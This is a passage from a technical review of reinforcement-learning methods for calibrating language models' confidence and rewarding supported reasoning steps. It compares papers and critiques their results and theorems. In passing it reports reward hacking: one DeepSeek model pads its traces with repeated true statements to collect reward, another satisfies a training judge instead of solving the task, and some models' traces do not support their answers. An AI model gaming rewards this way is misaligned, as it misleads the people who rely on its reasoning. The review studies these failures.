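The RLCR model writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. Most of the improvement does not depend on this text. Without it, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a model that wrote the analysis but was trained only with the outcome reward. To test whether the analysis is informative, the researchers trained classifiers to predict correctness from outputs with and without it. The analysis helped small classifiers, but classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about as well without it, which suggests that a capable model can get the same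 information from the solution itself.

### Confidence before and after the trace

In RLCR, the model states its confidence once, at the end. In *CALIBER*, the model also states it before the trace, and the two statements have different training targets. If six of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the first statement is 75% in all eight. The target for the second is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the two wrong ones.

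The first statement is hard to train alongside the rest because its target is the same for every attempt in a group, so its reward varies little and has little influence on GRPO's advantages. The researchers therefore trained it alone at first, for 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter model.

They retrained simplified versions of RLCR and other competing methods on the same mathematics problems. For the smaller model, the new method's final statement had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.211 for the outcome reward, and its accuracy was within a point of both. For the larger model, the new method was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR (0.022 against 0.029). The researchers used this same test set to choose each method's checkpoint, so these errors are probably a little low for every method.

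Questions from other fields are a better test. On these, the smaller model's calibration error fell from 0.149 with RLCR to 0.093 on GPQA's science questions, from 0.161 to 0.082 on TriviaQA, and from 0.546 to 0.296 on SimpleQA. But the model got only 5% of the SimpleQA questions right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence still averaged about 35%.

To test whether matching each statement to its own target mattered, the researchers swapped the targets. Swapping made no clear difference on mathematics for the smaller model but raised the error on all three other datasets for both models. Still, the trace changed the smaller model's confidence very little on those datasets. From the first statement to the second, confidence rose an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell 3.6 points when it was wrong.

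### Reading confidence from two tokens

A model that writes its confidence as a number has to sample that number like any other text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, identify two costs. If the written number $c$ varies from sample to sample, with mean $\bar c$ and variance $v$, its expected squared distance from a target $\tau$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-\tau)^2] = (\bar c - \tau)^2 + v,$$

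so the variation itself adds to the loss. A model that writes 50% half the time and 90% the other half loses 0.04 compared with one that always writes 70%. In practice, models avoid this by settling on a few favourite numbers, which right and wrong answers then share. The other cost is that nobody can differentiate through a sampled number. Training can tell the model how good its number was, but not directly which way to move it.

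Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, $H$ for high confidence and $L$ for low, and takes the confidence from their relative probability:

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}.$$

This value can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it directly by regression, much as Yaldiz and colleagues did with the decision token. During training, CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the model's confidence.

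With Qwen3-8B and one random seed, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 68.2% and 0.167 for RLCR. On programming, CREDO's calibration error was 0.052, while RLCR's averaged 0.075 over three seeds. CREDO's finer confidence scale is useful for abstention because it offers 372 possible thresholds on mathematics, while RLCR's offers 15. If each model answered only the half of the mathematics problems on which it was most confident, 98.6% of CREDO's answers would be correct, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's.

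Fan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the regression target. It averages the answer's outcome with the whole group's success rate, which makes training less noisy but pulls confidence towards the model's average success rate on the question. If the model solves a problem half the time and its present solution is certainly right, the confidence that minimises the loss with groups of eight is only 78%.

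Two comparisons suggest that simpler methods can achieve much of CREDO's calibration. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, CREDO's accuracy fell but its calibration error hardly changed (0.096 on mathematics). A model trained with the outcome reward alone, plus a separate component to predict whether each answer was right, had a calibration error of 0.106 on mathematics, nearly as low as CREDO's. On programming, its error of 0.125 was clearly worse than CREDO's.

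### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, as well as in its answer, $c_a$. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract

$$0.4\,(c_a-c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad 0.15\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

The first term rewards agreement between the two numbers, and the second penalises confidence in reasoning that led to an error. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through nonsense gets the same reward as one reached through a proof if the stated numbers are the same.

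The additional terms also make the reward slightly improper. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 57% confidence in the answer and 46% in the reasoning. This understates confidence in the answer by at most about 3 percentage points, but it could lower the measured error of an overconfident model without improving its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

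Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and report an average calibration error of 0.18 on mathematical tests, against 0.22 for RLCR, and 0.16 on other subjects, against 0.20. Accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher than with RLCR. They then shuffled the model's confidence scores at random among the questions, which kept the overall distribution of scores but broke their link to particular answers. The error rose to 0.19 on both groups of tests. This suggests that most of the advantage over RLCR came from the general level of confidence on mathematics, but from which answers got which scores on other subjects.

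The ablation raises more doubt about the role of reasoning confidence. The version with only the penalty for wrong answers had an error of 0.15 on other subjects, the lowest of any version. Its incentive for the answer's confidence is the same as in RLCR, and the model's best strategy is to state zero confidence in the reasoning every time, so the improvement can't come from a better incentive to assess the reasoning. Writing one low number may make the model write another, or the runs may have differed by chance.

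Lee and Lee also had a language model judge the reasoning. By this measure, their method improved the calibration of reasoning confidence and reduced the number of right answers with bad reasoning more than RLCR did. But the judge counted reasoning as correct if it supported the right answer, so the score partly measures whether the answer was right.

### Calibration without a check on the steps

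The table compares the calibration error of stated confidence in the three later studies. Each study used its own version of RLCR. The out-of-domain figures for *CALIBER* are averages over its three datasets, and those for Fan and colleagues come from models trained on programming and tested on mathematics.

| Study | Model | In-domain: outcome reward | RLCR | New method | Out-of-domain: outcome reward | RLCR | New method |
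|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBER* | 7 billion parameters | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| *CALIBER* | 30 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

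None of these rewards is based on the steps in the trace, and the derivation of RLCR shows why none needs to be. The expected reward depends only on the stated confidence and the chance that the answer is right. A model could name Elvis Presley as the artist in every trace about the song, answer 1991 from memory with 70% confidence, and still earn the full reward if answers of that kind are right 70% of the time. A model can therefore learn to be well calibrated on questions like those in training from checks on its final answers alone, and in some of these experiments it very nearly did.

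Calibration gained in this way is no evidence that a trace supports the answer or that the answer causally relies on the trace. Damani and colleagues trained one of their models on mathematics after a short round of supervised training. On questions from other subjects, this model often worked out the right answer in its trace and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Yet its calibration error on those subjects was 0.18, lower than the ordinary RLCR model's 0.25. Adding a prompt instruction not to give arbitrary numbers as final answers recovered most of the lost accuracy.

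It is unclear whether checking the steps would help on unfamiliar questions, where the errors are still large. It might, because a model's sense of which questions it usually gets right could fail in a new field, while an unsupported step would still suggest a problem. Of these papers, only *TruthRL* rewards the quality of reasoning directly, and it reports that the plain three-way reward generally worked better. But that experiment measured right answers, errors and abstentions, not whether better steps would make stated confidence more accurate.

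## How do training objectives reward supported steps, and what do they achieve?

The calibration rewards above depend only on the final answer and the stated confidence. Process supervision also gives the model feedback on its steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier in 2021 to judge candidate solutions to school math problems from GSM8K. Later verifiers, called process reward models, score every step of a solution. This approach is spreading to other kinds of tasks. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives feedback on the correctness of each intermediate judgment in a logic problem, and *VideoVera* (2026) compares the content and order of a model's steps about a video with those of a reference trace.

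### Rewarding factual steps

For factual questions, a verifier can compare each sentence of a trace with a text. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, do this with a method called FSPO, short for Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization. (The conference version of the paper is called *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.) A sentence $z_j$ scores $f(z_j) = 1$ if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it is neutral, like "Wait". The reward adds the average of these scores to the usual outcome reward:

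$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(z_j).$$

If all the answers in a group are wrong, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but these rewards can still provide one because they can differ between answers. FSPO also flips the sign of the advantage for some sentences, so training discourages contradicted sentences in outputs with a positive advantage and encourages entailed sentences in outputs with a negative advantage.

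Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 multi-hop questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's score on HaluEval, which tests whether it can tell a factual answer from a false one, rose from 48% to 83%, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65% to 90%. Both gains are measured against the base model, so they include any improvement that ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. In a separate test on HaluEval and one set of mathematics problems, FSPO did better than both GRPO with the outcome reward and GRPO with the combined reward but no sign changes.

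*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the trace into atomic facts and has GPT-4o-mini check each one against retrieved text. The reward has three parts: the share of supported facts, from 0 to 1; 2 points for a right answer, 1 for an abstention or −1 for an error; and 1 or −1 for the format. If we ignore the fact score, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

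After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and its abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. It got five questions right both before and after training, so the improvement came entirely from abstaining more often. That improvement is useful, but the factual reward did not cause most of it.

| Reward during training | SimpleQA: wrong | "I don't know" | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong | "I don't know" |
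|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 55.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| All three, but abstaining earns −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% | 8.7% |

The factual reward did not reduce errors on either set without the reward for the answer. Adding it to the format and answer rewards lowered errors by 3 points (nine questions) on SimpleQA but raised them by 17 points on the Chinese version. Ren and colleagues conclude that supervising the thinking process teaches a model the limits of its knowledge, but their results suggest that the model learns this mostly from the credit for abstaining. The factual reward may have helped in other ways, since the model trained on format and facts had the best score on GPQA's science questions (47.5%, against 39.4% with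 format alone).

Both methods need an outside text to check against, a dependence that *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticises in existing work. Both also give high scores to chains of true but irrelevant statements, a weakness that Gui and colleagues emphasise. Suppose a trace names Freddie Mercury correctly and then dates his death to 1987. One sentence is entailed and one contradicted, so FSPO's average is 0. If the model adds eight true sentences from the documents about Queen's albums, the average rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. That is nearly as much as the 1 point for a right answer, although the added sentences do not bring the trace closer to the right answer.

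### How FaithRL assigns credit to steps

FaithRL, the method of Gui and colleagues, checks steps against a narrower text. It gives its verifier only the evidence set, which contains the minimal facts needed for the answer, rather than all the documents. MuSiQue breaks each question down into sub-questions and answers, and Llama-3.3-70B rewrites these as statements, such as "Freddie Mercury died in year 1991." The same model then acts as the verifier, marking each sentence of the trace 1 if the evidence set supports it and 0 otherwise. A true sentence about Queen's albums scores 0 because the evidence set leaves out facts the question doesn't need. The verifier's instructions also call for a 0 if a sentence is only a plan or a restatement.

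The marks do not enter the reward. FaithRL first calculates an advantage $A$ for the whole output, as GRPO does, from a reward for the outcome alone. It then multiplies the training signal for each step by a weight $M$:

| | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | 1 | $\alpha$ |
| Zero or negative advantage | $\alpha$ | 1 |

In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0, so unsupported steps get no credit when the output does well, and supported steps get no penalty when it does badly.

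Suppose Llama-3.1-8B responds to the question about the song eight times, with four right answers, two abstentions and two errors. Under the reward described below, a right answer earns 0.328, an abstention 0 and an error −0.541. The mean is 0.029 and the standard deviation is 0.355, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.84 and an error has an advantage of −1.60. The table shows one right and one wrong output. For comparison, it applies the same advantages to GRPO and FSPO, although their own rewards would give different advantages.

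| Output | Sentence | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: 1991 | I need to find the artist first. | +0.84 | +0.84 | 0 |
| | The original artist was Freddie Mercury. | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| | Freddie Mercury was born in Zanzibar. | +0.84 | +0.84 | 0 |
| | Freddie Mercury died in 1991. | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| Answer: 1987 | The original artist was Freddie Mercury. | −1.60 | +1.60 | 0 |
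| | Freddie Mercury died in 1987. | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

FSPO has the odd effect of reinforcing an output's true sentences more strongly the worse that output is compared with the rest of its group. FaithRL avoids this by neither reinforcing nor penalizing those sentences.

In a successful trace, FaithRL gives the sentence about Zanzibar no credit but does not penalise it, although Gui and colleagues describe the method as penalising irrelevant steps. Training directly discourages such sentences only when they appear in outputs with a negative advantage. The formula also does not specify a weight for the final answer. If the answer keeps its full weight, as in ordinary GRPO, training still reinforces a lucky guess, though not the bad reasoning before it.

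Another problem is that the penalty can miss unsupported steps when a question is unanswerable. The paper defines the evidence set for such a question to include the fact missing from the documents, along with "I don't know". If the model recalls from memory that Freddie Mercury died in 1991 and answers 1991, the answer counts as an error. But the step "Freddie Mercury died in 1991" matches the evidence set, so it gets a weight of 0 and no penalty.

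### The geometric reward

The outcome reward depends on how the model performed before training. Let $x_0$ be its rate of correct responses and $y_0$ its rate of errors. Correct responses include abstentions on unanswerable questions. The reward, which Gui and colleagues call geometric, is

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{if the response is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains on an answerable question (a miss),} \\ -x_0 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

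By the threshold rule for rewards that penalise errors, attempting a question that the documents answer pays when the chance $p$ of being right is high enough:

$$p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue, which gives a threshold of 0.541/(0.541 + 0.328), or about 0.62. Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% and 16.3%, so its threshold is 0.78. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so only the ratio between the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one matters. The geometric reward is therefore equivalent to TruthRL's reward of 1, 0 and −1 with the penalty for errors raised from 1 to about 1.6 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen.

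The model usually can't determine with certainty that a question is answerable. If the question has a probability $u$ of being unanswerable, abstaining earns $u\,y_0$ on average, and the threshold rises to $(x_0 + u\,y_0)/(x_0+y_0)$. For Llama with $u = 0.2$, the threshold is about 0.70.

The reward comes from the paper's main measure of success, the truthful helpfulness score. To calculate it, we plot each model as a point, with its correct rate on the horizontal axis and its error rate on the vertical one. The origin, the untrained model $(x_0, y_0)$ and the trained model $(x_1, y_1)$ form a triangle. The score is the signed area of this triangle divided by the area we would get if the trained model were perfect, at the point (1, 0):

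$$\text{THS} = \frac{x_1y_0 - x_0y_1}{y_0} = x_1 - \frac{x_0}{y_0}\,y_1.$$

The untrained model scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1 (100 in the paper's tables). The trained model's average reward is $y_0x_1 - x_0y_1$, which is $y_0$ times the score, so raising one always raises the other.

The score therefore also favours FaithRL over methods trained with a different penalty for errors. For Qwen, averaged over the three test sets, one error lowers the score as much as 4.2 correct responses raise it. For Llama the figure is 2.0, so we can't compare scores between the two models.

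### Results against other training methods

Gui and colleagues trained both models on MuSiQue and tested them on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Unanswerable questions carry half the weight in each test. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers made questions unanswerable by removing a document with necessary evidence. They never removed the document for the first hop, because the question often names the first entity. They kept a question only if Qwen2.5-7B never reached the original answer in 32 attempts.

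| Averages over three datasets | Llama: correct | Wrong | Score | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.3% | 30.4% | 0 | 67.8% | 16.2% | 0 |
| RLCR, as implemented here | 56.8% | 39.1% | −23.3 | 61.3% | 28.5% | −58.0 |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 47.7 | 82.8% | 14.4% | 22.5 |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 54.4 | 82.2% | 9.3% | 43.3 |
| FSPO | 73.0% | 11.8% | 48.8 | 66.0% | 18.3% | −10.6 |
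| KnowRL | 78.7% | 17.7% | 42.4 | 75.8% | 20.1% | −8.3 |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 64.2 | 82.4% | 7.3% | 51.8 |

FaithRL had the lowest error rate of these methods for both models. Compared with the average of GRPO and TruthRL, its error rate was 4.7 points lower and its share of correct responses was 1.6 points higher. Its lead depends partly on the choice of score. If we simply subtract the share of errors from the share of correct responses, its lead over TruthRL shrinks from 9.8 to 6.4 points for Llama and from 8.5 to 2.2 for Qwen.

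The gain in correct responses came from abstaining on unanswerable questions. FaithRL answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly than GRPO did, both for Llama (77.0% against 80.2%) and for Qwen (70.7% against 78.2%). Qwen's misses rose from 5.5% to 20.7%. For Llama, TruthRL answered more of the answerable questions correctly than FaithRL (78.8% against 77.0%) and fewer incorrectly (9.7% against 11.3%). FaithRL's whole advantage over TruthRL for Llama came from abstaining on 91.7% of unanswerable questions, compared with 83.5% for TruthRL.

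The comparison with RLCR is weak evidence about that method. Gui and colleagues give the baseline's reward as 1 minus the Brier penalty, which leaves out RLCR's separate reward for correct answers. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy fell to zero when they trained with that penalty alone. If the description is accurate, we should expect the baseline's poor results in the table, because its reward lacks the correctness term.

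### Did the steps improve?

During FaithRL training on MuSiQue, the share of Qwen's steps that the verifier marked as supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful increase. This is the most direct evidence that FaithRL works as intended, but the verifier that measured the improvement also supplied the training signal. Because the verifier scores plans and restatements as 0, the model could also raise its share by leaving them out, without making fewer false claims. In the paper's two example questions, FaithRL's traces have three steps each, while GRPO's have six, several of which add little.

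The researchers also tested the models on mathematics, which neither method had trained on. They used the worked solutions as evidence sets.

| | GSM8K: GRPO | FaithRL | MATH500: GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.3% | 86.9% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers | 26.5% | 12.2% | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Supported steps | 67.5% | 74.1% | 45.2% | 52.3% |
| Supported steps when the answer was right | 72.7% | 79.5% | 55.0% | 64.2% |

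The paper reports this as an average accuracy gain of 10.8 points, but that gain is over GRPO, not over the untrained model. GRPO's training on factual questions could have made the model worse at mathematics, which would explain part of the gap. The paper also highlights a rise "from 52.3% to 68.3%" in supported steps within correct answers on GSM8K. Those percentages are shares of the steps in all answers, right and wrong, so they also rise when the model solves more problems. Among steps in correct answers only, the supported share rose from 72.7% to 79.5%.

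### What the step weights contribute

FaithRL combines two changes to GRPO, and the researchers also tested each one separately with Qwen.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 22.5 |
| With the geometric reward | 79.8% | 8.8% | 68.6% | 91.1% | 43.0 |
| With the step weights | 77.8% | 12.0% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 27.5 |
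| With both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% | 70.7% | 94.1% | 51.8 |

FaithRL reduced errors by 7.1 points. Its geometric reward, which depends on outcomes and ignores the steps, achieved 5.6 points of that reduction on its own. The step weights alone reduced errors by 2.4 points. Added to the geometric reward, they reduced errors by another 1.5 points and raised correct responses by 2.6 points. So most of the drop in errors comes from the outcome reward, and the step weights mainly recover correct responses lost under that reward. TruthRL's simpler reward reached almost the same score as the geometric reward (43.3 against 43.0), so the geometric derivation itself seems to have added little.

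The step weights alone also made Qwen slightly more likely to answer unanswerable questions, which Gui and colleagues call overconfidence. Correct abstentions fell most on HotpotQA, from 81.6% to 73.1%. One possible reason is the gap described above, where the penalty misses recalled facts that are not in the documents. In this experiment, rewarding supported steps did not teach the model to abstain unless the outcome reward did so too.

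The researchers also varied $\alpha$ from 1, where the weights have no effect, to 0. Correct responses rose from 79.8% to 82.4%. Errors fell from 8.8% to 7.3%, but not steadily, with 7.5% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 8.2% at 0.25. These fluctuations are about half the size of the effect attributed to the step weights, and the tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the effect on errors is uncertain. The whole method used only 13.7% more GPU time than GRPO.

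### Starting again from the last supported sentence

FaithRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, puts the verdict on each sentence directly into the reward. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the trace gets −1, including those in supported sentences, which Gui and colleagues exempt. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 if the context supports it and −1 if not, minus some penalties.

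The method also protects supported sentences that come before an error. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, it cuts the trace there and the model continues from the sentences before it. Suppose a trace names Freddie Mercury and then dates his death to 1987. The new attempt keeps the sentence about Mercury and might continue with 1991. If the first attempt earns −1 and the second earns +1, these rewards cancel out for the shared sentence. Training then discourages the continuation with 1987 and encourages the one with 1991.

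For the smallest DeepSeek distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the new attempt scored higher than the original 83% of the time. The verifier still found an unsupported sentence in 61% of new attempts, down from 88% of the originals.

The researchers trained three small models on multi-hop questions and tested them on five datasets. They measured accuracy as the overlap between each model's answer and the reference answer.

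| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supported answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 79.8% |
| | Accuracy | 44.9% | 38.7% | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supported answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| | Accuracy | 60.2% | 63.7% | 61.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
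| | Accuracy | 69.3% | 69.9% | 69.5% | 73.7% |

The method did best on every average, though its gains in supported answers were small for the two Qwen models. The paper's summary gives an average accuracy gain of 7.29% over the best baseline, but these results show a gain of 5.3 points over FSPO, the baseline with the highest average accuracy.

The traces improved too. On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. This is better evidence than the rise Gui and colleagues report, because the judge, Qwen3-32B, was not the verifier used in training. With GRPO, by contrast, the DeepSeek model's answers became better supported during training, but its traces became less so.

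Much of the improvement came from resampling. Without it, the DeepSeek model gave supported answers only 67.2% of the time, about the same as before training, and its accuracy was 54.3%. As in Gui and colleagues' work, marking individual sentences achieved less than the headline results suggest. The method also helped in mathematics, raising accuracy on GSM8K from an untrained baseline of 75.6% to 85.8%, compared with 79.2% for GRPO.

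### True sentences that add nothing

Nie and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model exploit the reward for true sentences. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, the model wrote several hundred words repeating that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*, and that this "aligns with" the information provided. The trace gives both birth years, 1921 and 1955, but never compares them.

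To prevent this, the method compares each new sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two mean nearly the same thing and the new sentence is supported, its reward falls by 0.2 for each time the trace has restated the earlier sentence. The first restatement receives 0.8 instead of 1, and the fifth receives nothing. Another penalty applies to repeated strings of words. Removing it lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 54.7%, whereas removing the restatement penalty lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

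These penalties apply to repetition but not irrelevance. The sentence about Mercury's birth in Zanzibar resembles nothing before it, so it would receive the full reward if the context mentions it. Gui and colleagues can exclude it because they have a list of the necessary facts, which most datasets lack. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) instead measures the usefulness of reasoning in code and mathematics by having a second, frozen model produce the solution from the first model's trace. The reward multiplies a score for the quality of the reasoning by how much it helps the second model, so a well-written trace that doesn't help receives no reward. Like the sufficiency score of Yu and colleagues, this does not test whether the first model relies on its trace.

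### Rewards for models that search

When a model uses a search engine, its trace contains thoughts, queries, retrieved documents and an answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Amazon, defines three links to check. Each query should follow from the thought before it, each thought should use the documents just retrieved, and the answer should follow from the last thought.

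The researchers started from Search-R1, an existing method that trains a model to search using an outcome reward. Its queries nearly always matched its thoughts, so they added rewards only for the other two links, from documents to thoughts and from the final thought to the answer. For the first, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet classifies whether a thought uses the documents. Its labels matched one author's in 91 of 100 cases. For the second, a program checks whether the answer appears in the final thought. The reward weights are 0.05 for using the documents and 0.02 for the answer check, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Performance fell with larger weights.

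| Training | Right answers | Thoughts that use the documents | Answers found in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Outcome and format rewards | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Outcome reward, then also a reward for using the documents | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Both rewards from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | – |

The second row shows how badly a trace can deteriorate without any loss of accuracy. In one case, the model's last thought was only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and it then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer must have come from the retrieved text or from memory, because the thought doesn't contain it.

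The timing of the reward for using the documents also mattered. When it applied from the start, the traces scored highest on that measure but accuracy barely improved. Xu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the judge instead of exploring ways to find the answer. They therefore trained with the outcome reward alone for one epoch, then phased in the document-use reward over half an epoch. This reduced the gain in the measured quality of the thoughts but raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the outcome reward alone. Three further runs gave accuracies between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain in accuracy is small but fairly stable.

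The paper says that it avoids circularity by using a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for evaluation. This is true of its survey of existing search models. For the models trained with the new reward, however, the judge used in training also scored document use, so the rise from 60.8% to 69.7% may partly reflect that judge's biases. The check on the last thought is a plain text search, so it avoids this problem. Scores on that check rose by 6 points even when training did not reward it.

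## Does maximising faithfulness provably prevent overconfidence?

Gui and colleagues also give a theoretical case for FaithRL. They argue that maximising faithfulness, in their strict sense of using exactly the evidence set, reduces overconfidence, in their sense of answering when the model should abstain. The case rests on two theorems. Theorem 4.1 compares how three training objectives affect misses, which are abstentions on answerable questions, and Theorem 4.3 states that FaithRL's updates follow the third of these objectives. (Theorem 4.2, which links the geometric reward to the truthful helpfulness score, is simple algebra and holds.)

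### The three objectives in Theorem 4.1

| Training maximises | Claimed effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| The chance of a correct response | Falls to 0 |
| The chance of avoiding an error | Rises to 1 |
| The chance of a faithful trace | Stabilises |

The proof in the paper's Appendix C compares the average reward for abstaining on an answerable question with the average reward for attempting it. If training rewards only correctness, then on the question about "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" with all the documents present, "I don't know" earns 0 and even a guess earns more on average, as in the exam Kalai and colleagues describe. Training therefore shifts probability from abstaining to attempting until misses disappear, which Gui and colleagues call overconfidence.

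If training only penalises errors, abstaining is completely safe and every attempt carries some risk, so the model ends up abstaining on everything.

If training rewards faithfulness, abstaining again earns 0, because it does not use the two facts about Freddie Mercury to derive the answer. An attempt earns 1 if it uses exactly those facts. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that on such questions, rewarding faithfulness works like rewarding correctness. The two objectives are supposed to differ on questions that the model cannot answer faithfully, where an attempt earns 0. They conclude that misses occur only where the model can reason faithfully, and that the miss rate settles at a level that matches its ability.

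The claim about avoiding errors is the soundest of the three. A model that always abstains makes no errors, whether or not it can tell which questions are answerable, so no other behaviour can produce fewer. The other two claims have gaps.

### Why a model trained for correctness still abstains

The proof covers only answerable questions and implicitly assumes that the model knows which ones they are. But the training set also contains unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is to abstain. A model that can't find the date of Mercury's death may not know whether the documents lack the date or the model overlooked it.

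Suppose a question has a probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and an attempt has a probability $p$ of being right if the question is answerable. Under the correctness objective, abstaining earns $u$ on average and attempting earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining is better when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

With $u = 0.2$, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 25%. Under Gui and colleagues' definitions, the only correct response to an unanswerable question is "I don't know", so a model can't answer one correctly by a lucky guess, although they remark that it might.

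The prompt makes the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. It tells the model to answer from the references "or your own knowledge", even though an answer from memory counts as an error if the documents don't contain the fact it needs.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analysed how training on one kind of question spills over to another. They studied a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, on tasks where the same verdict is right for some items and wrong for others. An update on one item also shifts the model's verdict on the rest, and they measured the strength of this coupling, $s$, from the model's gradients. If we apply their result to the correctness objective, a training step reduces misses only when

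$$\tilde p > s\,\frac{W_u}{W_a}.$$

Here $W_u$ and $W_a$ are the sums of $h(1-h)$ over the unanswerable and answerable questions respectively, where $h$ is the model's probability of attempting a question. Questions with $h$ near $1/2$ therefore count most. The term $\tilde p$ is the average chance of being right, also weighted by $h(1-h)$.

With no coupling ($s = 0$), any nonzero chance of being right reduces misses, as in the proof by Gui and colleagues. With full coupling ($s = 1$) and a model equally uncertain on both kinds of question, the condition becomes $p > u/(1-u)$, the threshold above. For the small logic problems in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, the coupling was 1.03 before reinforcement learning.

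As the model becomes consistent on the unanswerable questions, $W_u$ shrinks and the incentive to abstain fades. Misses could therefore still fall to zero if the model learned to recognise which questions are answerable. But there is good reason for such a model never to abstain on answerable questions.

The experiments fit this analysis. On MuSiQue, Llama trained with GRPO gave 79.7% correct responses and 13.1% wrong ones, which leaves 7.2% misses. Unanswerable questions make up half the weight and cannot produce misses, so the model abstained on 14.4% of the answerable ones. A finite training run can't refute a claim about where training eventually leads, but a comparison with Wei and colleagues is informative. With the same Llama model, their reward that treats every abstention as an error reduced abstentions on MuSiQue from 14.5% to 0.2%. The first part of Theorem 4.1 describes training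 like theirs, where abstaining never earns a reward. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different training questions and documents.

### Misses do not measure overconfidence

A perfect model would answer every answerable question and abstain on the rest. Its miss rate would be zero, so a zero miss rate is not a sign of overconfidence. The overconfidence that concerns Gui and colleagues shows most clearly on unanswerable questions, which the proof leaves out. Both rates can be calculated from their detailed results and are averaged here over the three test sets.

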